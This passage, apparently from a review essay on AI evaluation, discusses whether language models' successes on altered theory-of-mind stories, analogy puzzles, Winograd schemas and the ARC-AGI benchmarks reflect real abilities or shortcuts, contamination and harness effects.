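The last two rows are controls for simpler explanations. The sentences about recognising the label and recognising the contents are almost the same length, so the extra distance from the label can't explain most of the gain. "Visualises what is inside" also draws attention to the contents and to the character's mind, but it helped much less. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

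That is evidence against the simplest form of pattern matching, since the version GPT-4 passed was no closer to the standard story than the one it failed. But the successful hint nearly states the answer, because a character who has recognised popcorn knows that the bag contains popcorn. The model still has to use this fact about her knowledge instead of the label, but it no longer has to work out what she knows from what she can see. The result of Pi and colleagues therefore places the failure in that inference. As they acknowledge, the inference is arguably part of theory of mind, so the failure still counts against GPT-4.

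*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, which Ullman co-wrote, treats the transparent bag as an example of an auxiliary demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. An altered story may be longer, contain an unfamiliar word or require physical reasoning. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showed in 2024 that more demanding ways of asking a question lower the scores of smaller language models more than those of larger ones. A weaker model can therefore have an ability and still fail the altered test, as in the second numerical example above.

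People also find the altered stories harder. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people on a wide range of tests. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* reports that people did worse on stories with Ullman's kind of change than on the originals, and that the language models did worse still. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that adults find true-belief stories somewhat harder than false-belief ones, but the difference is far larger in models. The human drop should be subtracted before anyone attributes the rest of a model's drop to a shortcut, and in both cases a substantial difference remains.

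### Newer models on similar changes

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which did so badly on these altered stories, date from 2022 and 2023. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested more recent models, mostly reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Because Ullman's stories were public, the researchers wrote two new stories each for seven of the eight changes. They gave full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half marks if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself when asked to explain. The table gives the average mark in per cent.

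| Model | Misleading label (8 stories) | Character hears of the move (2) | Transparent containers (2) | Object on the container (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 88 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 81 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 69 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

The models now handle most of the changes that GPT-3.5 failed on, including transparent containers with a misleading label. They still fail almost completely on the two changes to the moved-object story where GPT-4 scored zero. With so few stories, the exact percentages mean little, but five models are unlikely to have failed the same four stories by chance.

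In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude listed the events correctly, identified the story as a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The summary did not mention that a flower on top of a suitcase is in plain view. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. The summary is consistent with that explanation, but it is equally consistent with Claude having recognised a familiar story and given the usual answer.

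Adding a sentence saying that Adu sees the flower, in the manner of Pi and colleagues, would help to separate the two explanations. A model that lacked only the picture should then get the answer right. People should take the test too, because some may reasonably answer that Adu will first look where he left the flower.

Other changes no longer cause difficulty. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers after the containers had changed places. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where the character had left the object. GPT-4o assigned it an average of 43% or about 77%, depending on the condition, and sometimes chose the container now in the original spot.

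Models have also improved on FANToM, a 2023 benchmark that replaces the short story with a conversation. People join and leave while others talk, and the questions are about who knows what. The strictest score requires a correct answer to every type of question about a piece of information. GPT-4 scored 12.3% on this measure in 2023. In a 2026 re-run on a fifth of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% and three other leading models scored above 60%, compared with 87.5% for people in the original study. A language model graded the answers in the re-run, so part of the rise may come from the grading.

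The remaining gap between models and people on FANToM depends on how the question is asked. Models do well when they choose between two descriptions of what someone believes, and less well when they have to list everyone who knows a fact. People score about the same on both. This may be because people keep track of who was present and answer every question from that, while models work out each answer separately. However, some errors come from excessive caution, such as leaving out a listener because she never said she had understood. A few of the benchmark's official answers are also questionable. In one conversation, a speaker mistakes Nina for Elena, and the benchmark marks a model wrong for taking that mistake into account.

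### When models absorb the altered items

Ullman didn't publish a program for generating altered stories because developers could train a model on its output until the model passed, and nobody would then know whether it had learned to reason about minds or had just covered more of the possible stories. In a footnote, Ullman apologises to future researchers because the paper itself was likely to have this effect.

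*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* uses the term "training away" for removing a model's failures by training it on the test items it got wrong. The paper compares this to adding answers to a multiplication program that only looks them up. Errors become rarer, but the program still can't multiply. The risk is greatest with closed models, because the company can collect the test questions researchers type in and update the model without announcing it. The paper therefore recommends testing downloadable models, which stay the same.

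The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the 27-point gain that Sclar and colleagues got from training on generated stories as evidence that models can do the task given the right training data. But training that removed the errors without giving the model the mechanism being tested would produce the same gain.

The results of de Haan and colleagues give some reason to think that recent progress isn't all due to models having learned from Ullman's paper. That paper contained all eight changes, and Shapira and colleagues then used all eight. If models had learned the published answers, they should have improved as much on transparent containers in the cat story as on transparent bags of popcorn, but they improved on the popcorn bags and hardly at all on the containers. However, developers may have trained on one kind of story more than the other for unrelated reasons, and better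 general reasoning could also have helped more with labels.

*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Kosinski, recommends the approach researchers use with animals. No single control can settle whether a chimpanzee understands what another sees, so researchers use many experiments to rule out alternative explanations, such as associative learning, one by one. With language models, each new control must also be new to the model, or its result may reflect training on the previous one.

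### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

A similar dispute concerns analogy. In a letter-string puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, giving "i j k m". Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of the analogy problems in their study, including puzzles like this one.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then altered the alphabet, either by reordering some letters or by using symbols instead of letters, and asked for analogies based on the new order. The relation between the strings was the same, but knowing the usual order of the letters no longer helped. People still did well, whereas the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. This comparison is stronger than the early ones on false belief because people took the altered test too.

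Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also required counting, a skill separate from analogy. To find what comes after a letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, the solver has to locate that letter in a list and count along, and language models of that time were poor at counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did. Code can do the counting, but the model still has to work out which rule to program, so the result supports the researchers' explanation.

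GPT-4's success with code doesn't completely answer Lewis and Mitchell, who had checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet. The models apparently had this skill in its simplest form but couldn't reliably use it within an analogy. The success with code matters more to the question of whether GPT-4 could see the abstract relation, while the original failure matters more to whether it could apply the relation flexibly without help.

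### Common and rare versions of one task

Thomas McCoy and colleagues used a more general method in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They compared tasks that are about equally complex but occur at very different rates in internet text. One comparison used a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers, but most other shifts are rare. Another compared multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, with multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which has no familiar use. GPT-4 did much better on the common versions.

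GPT-4 also did better when the answer was more probable, decoding 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. A system that applied the cipher rule perfectly would do equally well on both. But GPT-4 may still have had a rule, because an imprecise procedure combined with a strong expectation about the answer would give the same pattern. People reading smudged handwriting also do better with ordinary sentences, because their expectations help them fill in what they can't make out.

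In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better than earlier models, with especially large gains on rare versions of tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It was still more accurate when the answer was probable text, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. Accuracy alone would have hidden part of this difference, since a model can score equally well on two versions of a task while using many more tokens on one.

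### Centaur and changed instructions

The dispute over Centaur involves altering the instructions rather than the task. Marcel Binz and colleagues made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did in almost every experiment. In one test on an altered task, Binz and colleagues replaced the spaceships in a well-known decision task with magic carpets, and Centaur still predicted people's choices well.

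Wei Liu and Nai Ding made a more drastic change in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (2025). They removed the task instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always choose option J. A participant who understood the new instruction would press J every time. Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions, and in some tasks it still did better than the standard psychological models. Liu and Ding concluded that it relied on statistical patterns in the data and did not properly understand the instructions.

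The experiment shows that Centaur can score well on some of these tasks without using the instructions, so a good score there is weak evidence that it understands them. It is less clear that Centaur made a mistake, because it predicts each choice partly from the same person's earlier choices, and that person was plainly not following the altered instruction to press J every time. A sensible observer who saw those choices would also stop expecting the person to obey. Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, which suggests that it made some use of them.

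A fairer test would give real participants the changed instructions and measure how well Centaur predicts their first choices, when there are no earlier choices to reveal the pattern.

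## Benchmarks rebuilt after each defeat: Winograd schemas and ARC-AGI

Altering a test item removes one shortcut from one story. Some designers have replaced a whole benchmark once machines could pass it. Winograd schemas and ARC-AGI are the two best-known series, and both have run long enough to show which shortcuts each new version removed and which it left.

### Pairs of sentences that differ in one word

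The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better measure of understanding than the Turing test. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A reader has to say what is too large. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. People answer so easily that they may not notice the ambiguity, and they seem to rely on knowing how objects fit into containers.

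In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain why the designers thought that word statistics would not be enough. The team includes two people who helped Levesque develop the test and one who later helped to beat it. Each question used one sentence chosen at random from a pair in which changing one word changes the answer. A rule such as "pick the nearest noun" gives the same answer to both sentences, so it is right half the time. To do better, a program had to use the changed word, and the designers tried to exclude items in which that word was associated with one of the nouns. For example, they would have rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because it is going so "fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

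This second rule was hard to apply. Levesque and his colleagues had suggested using Google searches to check for associations, but search counts ignore context. In 2018, Trichelair and colleagues found that simple associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 standard items. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which suggests the roof because people repair roofs much more often than trees.

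The larger problem was that the designers had estimated how often a system without common sense would pass from the shortcuts available in 2010. In a February 2011 email to Ernest Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would lead engineers to invent clever brute-force techniques for this one type of sentence without making any progress on understanding. Others suggested making systems explain their answers, but the designers decided against it because they had no clear way to mark the explanations.

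### How the schemas fell

The only Winograd schema competition took place in 2016, when six systems answered 60 new questions about pronouns. The best system scored 58%. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than guessing, so using new questions worked as intended.

Language models trained on large amounts of text then raised scores within about a year. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer on WNLI, a version of the challenge with previously unpublished test items. In May 2019, a system by Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% on the 273 standard items. By June another team had scored 89.0% on WNLI, and by November a third team had reached 90.1% on the standard items, where people score about 95%.

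The WNLI result is especially informative because the model could hardly have memorised unpublished items. However, the most successful systems had been trained on other Winograd-style questions. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) suggested that the progress came from lax scoring, surface cues the designers had missed, and knowledge leaking in from large training corpora. When they corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly.

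### WinoGrande's larger and filtered test

Sakaguchi and colleagues, who had produced the 90.1% result, tried to build a better test with *WinoGrande* (2019), partly by making it larger. There were fewer than 300 of the original schemas because Davis had written most of them himself, at about three an hour. WinoGrande has about 44,000 items written by paid online workers, who each received a random topic so that they wouldn't keep writing similar sentences.

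*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes the other change, a filter called AfLite. The researchers computed an embedding of every item and trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. They discarded items that more than 75% of the classifiers answered correctly, then repeated the process. This left 12,282 items.

*WinoWhat* (2025), a later study of the benchmark, reports that people scored 94% on the new test and the best model 79.1%. The filter had removed items that were easy to answer from a language model's own representations, so similar models would have scored lower on the remaining items even if some of the discarded ones had been good tests of common sense. The model's lower score therefore doesn't measure how much it had relied on shortcuts. The gap between people and models then narrowed again. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023,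 and Llama 2 scored 69.2% with 7 billion parameters and 80.2% with 70 billion.

WinoGrande also made it easier to train models for the test, because its developers released about 41,000 training items written in the same way as the test items. The larger scale reduced quality. Kocijan and colleagues say that many items are flawed and fall far short of Levesque's original rules.

### What the designers concluded

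Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the original Winograd Schema Challenge was easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. Its designers had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret pronouns, a machine would have to use it too. Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any benchmark made of many short examples of one simple task can test common sense, because developers can build a similar training set. The risk is greatest when the training and test items are drawn at random from the same collection. They suggest using open-ended questions about long documents, or new tasks explained in words, although the answers would be harder to mark.

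Kocijan and colleagues also saw little evidence that the language models of 2022 could use common sense consistently. They based this on nonsensical answers that models gave outside the schemas, and more recent models would need a fresh assessment. The models that solved the schemas may still have known something about trophies and suitcases. The researchers point out that a model might be able to use such knowledge to interpret pronouns but not for anything else. Asking the same model to plan how to pack a van could test this, because the task depends on the same facts about size but doesn't require interpreting a pronoun.

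### Puzzles with a new rule each time

In 2019, AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, which gives every puzzle a different rule to try to prevent practice from helping. The accompanying paper defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling every closed outline with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and being inside something, so solvers need little prior knowledge.

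ARC-AGI is meant to test the ability to learn a new rule from a few examples. Chollet and his colleagues keep the scoring tasks hidden. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did poorly for years. The first to do well were OpenAI's reasoning models, especially o3 in December 2024.

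Chollet called o3's result a breakthrough but said that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a critique of the more enthusiastic readings, similarly argues that the tasks have a very specific structure, since each has a single correct answer that depends on finding the simplest rule. A system could become very good at them and still be poor at learning other things.

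The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, has replaced the test twice.

| Version | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% (2020 competition) | 98.5% (several models, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24.03% (2025 competition) | 91.25% (2026 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026, depending on the software around the model) |

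ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but used rules with more steps. People needed about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% in the competition in December 2026 and was one of four entrants to pass 85%. Competition systems have to run offline on limited hardware. Commercial models do not have these limits, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-2.

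### Practising for hidden puzzles

Because the scoring tasks are hidden, a model can't copy their answers. But it can practise on similar tasks, and ARC Prize (2025) believes that this has helped the leading models. In its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize presented the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches the benchmark's colour code.

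This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material and learned it well, but much weaker evidence about how it solved the puzzles, because knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle. The public training tasks alone could have taught it the colours. ARC Prize says it can't tell whether developers trained on such material intentionally, or exactly how much it helped.

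*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could train a model on large numbers of practice puzzles. The model writes new puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, a hidden test puzzle might resemble the practice puzzles so closely that the model would have little left to learn. Kocijan and colleagues describe the same danger, that test items can be too similar to training items. Practice had the same kind of effect in the murder-mystery experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues.

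Results from small, specialised systems help to show that a good ARC score can be strong evidence that a system finds rules in grids but poor evidence that it learns quickly in general. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that a program with no neural network solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, about the same as the third-placed entry scored on the hidden tasks in 2025. CompressARC, a neural network with only 76,000 parameters, solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks after training only on the puzzle it was solving. Since it hadn't trained on other puzzles, it must have found the rules from a few examples, but it can't do anything else.

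Some of the strongest competition entries write programs, which makes it easier to see that they have found a rule. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public competition leaderboard. Several copies of an open-weight model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step reviews and revises the results. A short program that reproduces every example and then gives the right answer for a new grid has almost certainly captured a rule, but it doesn't show how much practice the model needed before it could write such programs.

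### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or what the goal is. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers made two changes in response to practice. They published only 25 of the 135 games and made the hidden ones different from these. They also checked new games for similarity to old ones. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

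The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For a completed level it is roughly

S = (h ÷ a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person took and a is the number the model took. The full formula limits the credit for being faster than people and gives later levels more weight. A model that finished every level but took three times as many actions as people would score only 11%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed to learn the games.

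In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize contrasted these scores with its claim that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, 145 (42%) of which succeeded, so a typical person would not have come close to 100%.

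### What the early low scores measured

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* took this as a sign that the model lacked a kind of intelligence that people have, and stated that people reliably score over 90%. In May, ARC Prize had studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of under 1% to three systematic reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

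OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble to the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and interaction with a test. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. In longer games, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

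OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had its history summarised when it grew too long. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on those games, so a model that had apparently lacked a human ability scored not far below the average person.

OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if any customer can use them, but objects to harnesses designed for the benchmark. Such harnesses can raise scores much further. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the same model reached 85.1% on the public games with a harness that let it run code, keep a memory and test predictions about each game. Some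 of that improvement may be due to the work of the people who wrote the harness and its instructions.

An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows why ARC Prize distrusts specialised harnesses. On a version of a game called TR87, the model scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness designed around some games doesn't help with others. The TR87 score also shows that the model could read the grids and choose sensible moves once it had a suitable strategy. The comparison is imperfect, though, because BP35 is also harder for people. Only 2 of the 14 who tried it succeeded, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87.

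OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, provides the clearest measurement of the harness's effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on 55 hidden games under two conditions. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider's harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
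|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, the same model scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the other. If we treat these scores as rough pass rates, a system that can learn the games would fail 82.5% of the time in the standard harness. Even if every system without the ability failed, a failure would lower the probability that a model has the ability from 50% to only 45%.

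The standard harness usefully measures how well a model selects what to write down. It also tests every developer's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the provider's harness allows a fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses.

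Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol, the older model, had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement in two months that the harness can't explain.

### What Astra's success is evidence for

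Astra had not seen the hidden games in ordinary training data. ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of leaks, since models receive these games through their developers' servers, but it reserves another 55 games for its competition. Tufa Labs won that competition in December with 72.56%, using a system that ran offline. Leaked games are therefore unlikely to explain the general progress on ARC-AGI-3. Luck is even less likely to explain it, because the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts.

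The number of actions is better evidence of learning than the score alone. With the provider's harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median excludes people who did not complete the level. A system that explored blindly would have needed many more actions. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition worked largely by exploring as much of each game as possible, and scored 12.58% and 6.71%.

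Practice could still explain some of Astra's speed. People who have played hundreds of puzzle games also learn a new one faster, and ARC Prize didn't select its testers for such experience. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train a model on many artificial games in the same style. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did this. If it did, Astra would still have had to discover the rules of each hidden game, but its training would already have narrowed down what they might be.

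Astra's notes suggest it was working out the details of each game. It invented a compact notation, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. Other notes recorded which cell operated which control. In another test, where it could write and run code, Astra began a maze game with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and for moving guards, revisions that a stored solution wouldn't need. It also checked its predictions against what happened.

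But all these examples come from public games, and ARC Prize has released recordings of people playing them, so Astra may have trained on those recordings. Notes from the hidden games would be stronger evidence, especially if they showed the model adopting a wrong rule and then correcting it.

The best explanation of the results is that Astra learns the rules of unfamiliar grid games efficiently. The results are much weaker evidence of how well it learns outside such games. Even success on the earlier ARC puzzles can transfer poorly to the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. These models may lack abilities that the games require, such as exploring or choosing a goal. An unsuitable harness may also have lowered their ARC-AGI-3 scores, so these need the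 same caution as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

ARC Prize takes a similar view. It says that ARC-AGI-3 required models to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and reach a goal without instructions, and that Astra "clears this bar". It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are far simpler than the real world. It also admits that it had expected efficiency to remain a difference between people and AI even after models could complete the games.

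According to Faisal, by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its provider's harness and 70.3% with the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can invent new ideas. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard, so low initial scores partly result from how it selects them. A model might fail these tasks because it can't invent new ideas, or for a more ordinary reason, such as losing track of its earlier reasoning. Running each model in more than one harness from the start would help distinguish between these causes.

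## Evidence from how a model reaches its answer

GPT-6 Astra's notes provided some evidence of how it was playing the ARC-AGI-3 games that its score could not provide. Researchers also look for such evidence more systematically, by asking a model to state the rule behind its answer or checking whether its answers to related questions are consistent. If they can download the model, they can also examine and change its internal activity while it works.

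Two systems can get the same score in very different ways. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a comparison of programs that control simulated walking robots. One very simple program did not use the robot's sensors but scored about as well on the usual benchmarks as programs that had learned to walk by trial and error. When the sensors became noisy, the learned programs performed much worse, while the simple one kept working.

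Evidence about process can therefore remain useful after a pass has lost its value. Let r be a finding about process, such as a model stating the intended rule. The likelihood ratio for a pass and r together is

[P(pass | M) ÷ P(pass | not M)] × [P(r | pass, M) ÷ P(r | pass, not M)].

In the toy model, a large enough corpus brings the first ratio down to 1. The second ratio can stay high if systems that pass by a shortcut rarely produce r. If 90% of passing systems with the mechanism produce r and 30% of those without it do, the second ratio is 3, which raises the probability that a system has the mechanism from 50% to 75%.

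### Asking for the rule

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 but simpler, each built around one of 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConceptARC's 480 test grids. The researchers asked each model to state the rule in words as well as complete the grid. They then judged whether each rule was the one the designers intended, a different rule that still fitted the examples, or a wrong one. When four of the researchers classified a sample independently, any two agreed on about 85% of the rules.

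In one puzzle, the right answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received the colours as numbers, and Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the numbers that appear least often. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, although the number assigned to each colour is arbitrary. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the box around it. That rule would also have solved the puzzle's other test grids, so nobody could have detected it from the score.

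With access to Python and grids given as numbers, o3 stated the intended rule for 72.7% of the grids it got right, Gemini for 72.4% and Claude for 80.3%. The figure for people was 91.1%, but it leaves out the 19% of their rules that the team could not classify. In the extreme case where none of those was the intended rule, the human figure would be 74%, so the true gap could be smaller than it looks. People also saw the grids as pictures, so they could not have used a rule about numbers.

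The models did far worse when they, too, had to work from pictures. The table gives percentages of all 480 grids.

| Model | Numbers: correct grid | Numbers: intended rule | Pictures: correct grid | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

When the puzzles were shown as pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often got the grid's size wrong or put an object slightly out of place, so their scores underestimated how often they had found the intended rule. When the puzzles were given as numbers, o3 and Claude stated the intended rule equally often, but o3 got many more grids right. About half of o3's lead came from correct grids for which it had stated a different rule.

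### Whether the stated rule produced the answer

A model could reach an answer in one way and then state a rule that merely fits it. Beger and colleagues found that, when grids were presented as numbers, the rules that models stated matched the grids they produced in 92–98% of cases. The published percentages also imply that o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. But a model that made up its rules afterwards could produce both results. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell calls stated rules only a first approximation to an explanation of the answer.

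Changing something that matters only to the stated rule is more informative. Since many of the unintended rules relied on the numbers, the team replaced the numbers with symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's accuracy on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. A solver that used only shapes and positions should have done equally well with numbers or symbols. However, GPT-5.2 may also have found the symbols harder to read, and the team had not classified its rules.

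Training data contains explanations as well as answers. Textbooks explain that Maxi looks in the cupboard because he believes the chocolate is still there, and a model can learn that explanation along with the answer. The same is true of grid puzzles. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset that describes ARC puzzles in ordinary language, and notes that the original ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023. As such text accumulates, a good explanation becomes weaker evidence for the same reason a correct answer does.

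An unusual explanation remains more useful as evidence. Nobody is likely to have published the rule about the second-smallest number, so Claude probably worked it out from the examples.

### Whether a model's answers fit together

A shortcut for predicting what people will do would not usually also give matching answers about why they did it. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* to test whether GPT-4o has a single model of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. They argue that such a model should apply to different situations and work both from mental states to actions and from actions to mental states, even if it differs from a person's.

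In their first task, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o was given what Jason believed was in each container, what was really there and which fruit he liked, then predicted which container he would open. The second task has the same structure but takes place at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or a mixture.

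The researchers compared GPT-4o with a simple rule-based model of human reasoning, which chooses the nearer or earlier option unless the character believes that only the other one offers something he likes. A draft by Muchovej and colleagues gives the rates of agreement over all 243 versions of each task. The last two rows of the table follow from those rates, assuming that GPT-4o always chose one of the two options.

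| | Fruit | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the rule-based model | 87% | 60% |
| Chose the farther or later option when it was right | 34 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Chose it when it was wrong | 29 of 207 | 97 of 207 |

Always choosing the box would have matched the rule-based model in 85% of the fruit versions, so 87% agreement is not impressive in itself. GPT-4o chose the basket in 34 of the 36 versions that called for it, which is much better evidence that it was combining beliefs with desires.

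In all 97 of its errors with films, GPT-4o chose the later film when the earlier one would do. Some of these choices may be reasonable. A man who dislikes romance might prefer to wait for a pure action film because he cannot watch only the action half of a mixed one, whereas a man who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box. This explains at most 18 of the errors. In the others, GPT-4o may not have treated waiting as a drawback. Muchovej and colleagues also suspect that agreement fell because the drawback had changed from effort to time. A mistake about how much people mind waiting is not clearly a failure to reason about beliefs.

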